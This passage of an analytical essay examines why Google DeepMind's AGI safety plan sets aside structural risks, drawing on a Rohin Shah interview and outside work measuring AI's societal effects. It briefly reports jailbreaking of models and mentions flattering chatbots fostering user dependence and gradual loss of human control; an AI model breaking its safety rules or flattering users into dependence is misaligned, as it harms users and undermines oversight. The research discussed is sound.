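When Wiblin asked what the plan treats as a lower priority, Shah talked about how far ahead the team plans and did not mention structural risks. The team relies on the paper's assumption of smooth progress and usually prepares for problems three months to five years ahead. It does not try to solve every problem that a far more intelligent system might create, and Shah thought it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen them all.

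This answer does not show that Shah considers structural risks unimportant, since the question was broad and the paper already explains why it excludes them. But a planning period of up to five years is a poor fit for some structural risks. New laws and institutions can take longer than that to create, so waiting until a problem is close may leave too little time.

Shah's remarks about governance are closer to the subject. 80,000 Hours titled that part of the interview "Governance might be a bigger bottleneck than alignment". Shah argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, it should also speed up safety research, because the two are similar. Governance requires different skills, and governments may be unwilling to hand such work to AI. Technical safety could therefore keep pace with AI while laws and public institutions fall behind.

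If this is right, there is more reason to doubt that structural risks leave plenty of time to respond. Shah said faster governance was one of the two things they would work on if they had to change careers.

The interview also describes one real change at Google DeepMind. A year or two earlier, researchers had often shown that they could use prompts to get AI models to break their safety rules, which is known as jailbreaking. According to Shah, the company had not tried to prevent this, because its models were not yet capable enough for misuse to be a major concern. Safety mainly meant protecting users from harm that the model caused unintentionally. By late 2025, the models were more capable, and the company was trying to stop jailbreaks.

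That is a shift towards the severe dangers covered in the AGI safety paper. Shah attributed it to what the models could do, not to a decision that everyday harms mattered less. The company still tested for those harms before a launch.

Limited capacity may explain some of the narrowness too. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, accuracy and fluency in many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else. Shah said that AI companies care about safety but "can only do a few things at a time". If so, a structural risk with no obvious technical remedy would probably get less attention than a fault that engineers can fix, even if nobody has decided that the risk is unimportant. This account comes from someone inside the company and doesn't cover how Google DeepMind chooses its priorities.

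Wiblin asked which problems only national governments could address. Shah had no particular examples in mind but said somebody needed to watch AI companies and hold them accountable. If AI changes the world that quickly, unforeseen problems are bound to arise, and Shah thought "it would be so shocking" if none of them needed government action. Shah had not worked out how governments could keep up and did not know whether anyone else had.

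## Who measures the effects on society if the developer does not?

Several groups outside the AI companies have started to measure how AI affects society, but they lack much of the data and some of the methods they need. Both Google DeepMind papers leave work to such groups. Weidinger and colleagues want legitimate institutions to set thresholds for acceptable performance, and Shah and colleagues expect new norms and institutions to reduce structural risks. Outside researchers have made some progress in measuring AI's effects on jobs, but they know much less about slower changes, such as people losing the skills they need to oversee AI.

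### Measuring how ready a country is

According to the 2023 framework, most evaluations tested AI systems and few examined the society around them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) tried to narrow that gap. It starts from the idea that the same model can do more damage in one country than in another. For example, a model that helps criminals break into computers is more dangerous where hospitals run outdated software and nobody is on call to respond.

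Gandhi and colleagues took their method from disaster research, in which planners have to judge a community's strength before a flood or an epidemic arrives. The method is to choose a risk and then look for figures that indicate how well a country could withstand it. The researchers tried this on Australia, using public data.

| Property | Meaning | Example from Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, against an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries |
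| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it | A national centre responds to cyber incidents around the clock |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term | Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

A government could use the results to decide where to spend money, and a developer could use them to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in a particular country.

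Gandhi and colleagues did not try to give Australia an overall score in this exploratory trial. They found the results hard to interpret because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough and had not collected the same figures for other countries. Some figures also conflicted. Australia ranked fifth in the world on one index of healthcare capacity but had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. They could conclude only that Australia might benefit from improvements such as larger medical stockpiles and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

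The framework measures a country's readiness for harm, not the harm itself. The Australian trial covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, which the 2025 AGI safety paper already treats as misuse. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI but found the definitions too undeveloped. They suggest that later versions could cover over-reliance on AI, loss of skills and AI failures in financial markets, which are closer to the risks that Shah and colleagues set aside.

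### What researchers know about systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own goals and act on them.

The main problem in measuring AI's effects on jobs is that few researchers know who uses it at work. Most studies therefore rely on "exposure", a measure of whether AI could do or assist with the tasks in a job. By one estimate, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed. But exposure is a poor substitute for data on actual use, because an accountant counts as exposed even if their firm has banned AI.

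There is less evidence on autonomy. In one study, clinicians who had worked with AI for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. If this happened across many professions, fewer people could notice when an AI system was wrong. Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative and write that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them. Researchers also disagree about how to define autonomy in this setting, and they have had little time to study long-term use.

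Researchers would need more than additional data to track a gradual loss of human control. They would first have to decide what to count, and then work out how small changes in many people add up.

More than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. They concluded that researchers greatly neglect AI's effects on society, partly because the effects are diffuse. They asked for studies of how often particular harms occur in real use, and for trials of chatbots' effects on mental health that begin with a few users and expand gradually, as drug trials do. They also asked which measures governments and companies could use to reduce wider harms.

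The participants made society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a separate research priority, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also called for institutions that would stop people from gradually losing influence to AI, but were unsure whether existing institutions could adapt in time. Structural risk was therefore on an international research agenda by 2026. However, as in 2025, the participants left out policy research, which new institutions would depend on.

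### What outside reviewers check

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, slightly above the median of 18%.

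One criterion is which known risks a company covers. The reviewers suggest the four areas in Google DeepMind's policy: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. No other company covered all four. None of these areas concerns employment, inequality or trust in public information, so a company could cover all four without measuring any of these.

Companies could still earn credit in the assessment for finding previously unknown kinds of risk and for explaining why they leave out a known one. No company scored above 10% on the first criterion, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 did on the second. Shah and colleagues explained why they excluded structural risks, but they did so in a research paper, and the reviewers read only the companies' formal safety policies.

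Some companies also choose risks by criteria that slow harms are less likely to meet. OpenAI's and Meta's published criteria include whether a harm is measurable and whether it is instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual loss of human control might be impossible to reverse, but it would not count as measurable until somebody developed a way to measure it.

Leaving a risk out of a safety framework also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the developer can't break a commitment that the framework doesn't make. It is also unclear what would count as a violation.

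Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they promised, so a low score does not prove that a company neglects a risk in practice. Google DeepMind has also revised its policy since the assessment.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues came closer to the question of social effects in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026). They adapted Gandhi and colleagues' method to ask whether a company makes society more or less able to cope with AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on 16 indicators, such as how much freedom the company gives its agents and whether it repairs the harm they cause.

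In its documents, Microsoft wrote most about measures that also help sell its products, such as security tools and ways to verify an agent's identity. It wrote less about measures that could conflict with its commercial interests, including emergency shutdowns, public incident reports and remedies for people an agent harms. Simons and colleagues caution that Microsoft may do things it does not publish. They also studied only one company, and their method shows what Microsoft says it does rather than the effects on society.

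### What happened to freelance writers

Outsiders can measure some effects directly. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite followed writers on an online labour platform after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

The release happened on a single date that no freelancer chose, so the researchers could clearly separate the periods before and after it. But a drop in earnings after that date could have had another cause, such as a weak economy. Further research on freelancers found that demand for skills ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. This makes a general slump less likely as the explanation.

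Linking ChatGPT use to a fall in hiring would have required records from both OpenAI and a labour platform. The platform's records show jobs and pay, but not which clients stopped hiring because they had started using ChatGPT. OpenAI could see people asking for help with writing but had no record of the jobs they would otherwise have advertised.

The result also applies to only one platform over a short period. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Other research found that employment in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen for younger workers but held steady or risen for older ones. National averages can therefore hide harm to a particular group, and job losses in one trade do not show that total employment is falling.

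*When the Scaffold Stays On*, published in 2026, shows how much harder such research becomes when researchers do not know who used AI. It studied elite programmers through public contest records and used three features of their practice as signs of AI use. Attributing a later difference between groups to AI required the groups to have followed similar trends beforehand. In the only comparison that allowed a proper check, the earlier trends differed on all three measures. Although the public records were plentiful, they lacked the information needed to separate AI's effect from changes already under way.

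### Who has the data

Gandhi and colleagues point out that governments are well placed to collect data on regions and industries, while developers can see what their models can do and how people use them. A labour ministry may know that fewer translators have work, but it cannot look through chatbot conversations to find out why.

OpenAI's figures on its own users show what a developer can measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Another 0.07%, or about 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. Outside researchers would struggle to find such a small share of users with a survey, and they cannot check OpenAI's count without access to its data. Even OpenAI cannot tell from the count alone whether ChatGPT caused any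 of these crises.

Developers also control the product, so a company can give a random group of users a less flattering version of its chatbot and see whether they become less dependent on it. Outside researchers can run similar experiments with their own volunteers, but they cannot change the product that millions of people use every day.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports that private companies own most of the data on how people naturally use AI over time, and that the public cannot study it. Researchers have found some ways around this:

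- **Donated conversations:** The researchers behind *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had agreed to share for payment through a data company. This gives researchers real conversations, but people who sell their chat histories may differ from those who refuse, especially when the subject is health or money.
- **Public posts:** Dai and colleagues studied a public forum about ChatGPT on Reddit. They found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. Such posts can provide an early warning, but they do not show how common the problem is among people who never post.
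- **Access by law:** The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to some data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, describe restrictions on who can get the data, gaps in what researchers receive and limits on how they can use it. They doubt that this access is good enough for independent scrutiny.

Developers have good reason to be careful with this information, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a leak could do serious harm. Developers can reduce this danger by publishing totals or by letting approved researchers work inside a secure system. But they also have a commercial reason to say little, particularly if the results might make their products look harmful.

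### Does leaving the work to others create a gap?

Critics can object that a developer has not divided the work if no one outside the company can do the rest. The evidence supports much of this objection. Outside bodies exist, but Gandhi and colleagues have tested their framework only on misuse, SaferAI's suggested risk areas leave out most effects on society, and economists often have to guess who uses AI.

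Simons and colleagues raise a related concern that the language of "resilience" can make AI's effects seem inevitable and leave everyone else responsible for adjusting to them. They found that guidance on recommended uses in Microsoft's documents shifted responsibility for safe deployment to customers. A small business that buys an AI agent may know its own work well, but it cannot investigate what happens when thousands of other businesses buy the same agent.

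Relying on others to pay for the work is risky too. Bengio and colleagues argue that individual organisations tend to invest too little in making society more resilient because the benefits are spread so widely. Many harms from AI also fall on people other than the developer and its customers, so the developer has less financial reason to prevent them.

In the paper's defense, limiting its subject did not create this gap. Researchers already lacked methods for measuring society-wide effects when Shah and colleagues wrote their plan, and another chapter on structural risk would not have supplied them. A technical paper can leave out structural risk without doing harm, as long as someone else works on it.

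In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to concentrate on risks from the most capable AI, dropping bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the previous year's report had covered. They did not suggest that these harms had become unimportant, and they named a United Nations scientific panel among the bodies that consider wider effects. Shah and colleagues named no equivalent body for structural risks. That is a weakness in how they left the subject to others, but it does not mean every safety paper must cover every risk.

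This reply is a better defense of the paper than of a developer that keeps its usage data private. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because they are hard to solve, in part because solutions need new institutions and broad political agreement. A company can publish anonymous totals showing which occupations use its models, and for which tasks, without new institutions or political agreement. Economists could then compare those totals with public records of jobs and wages.
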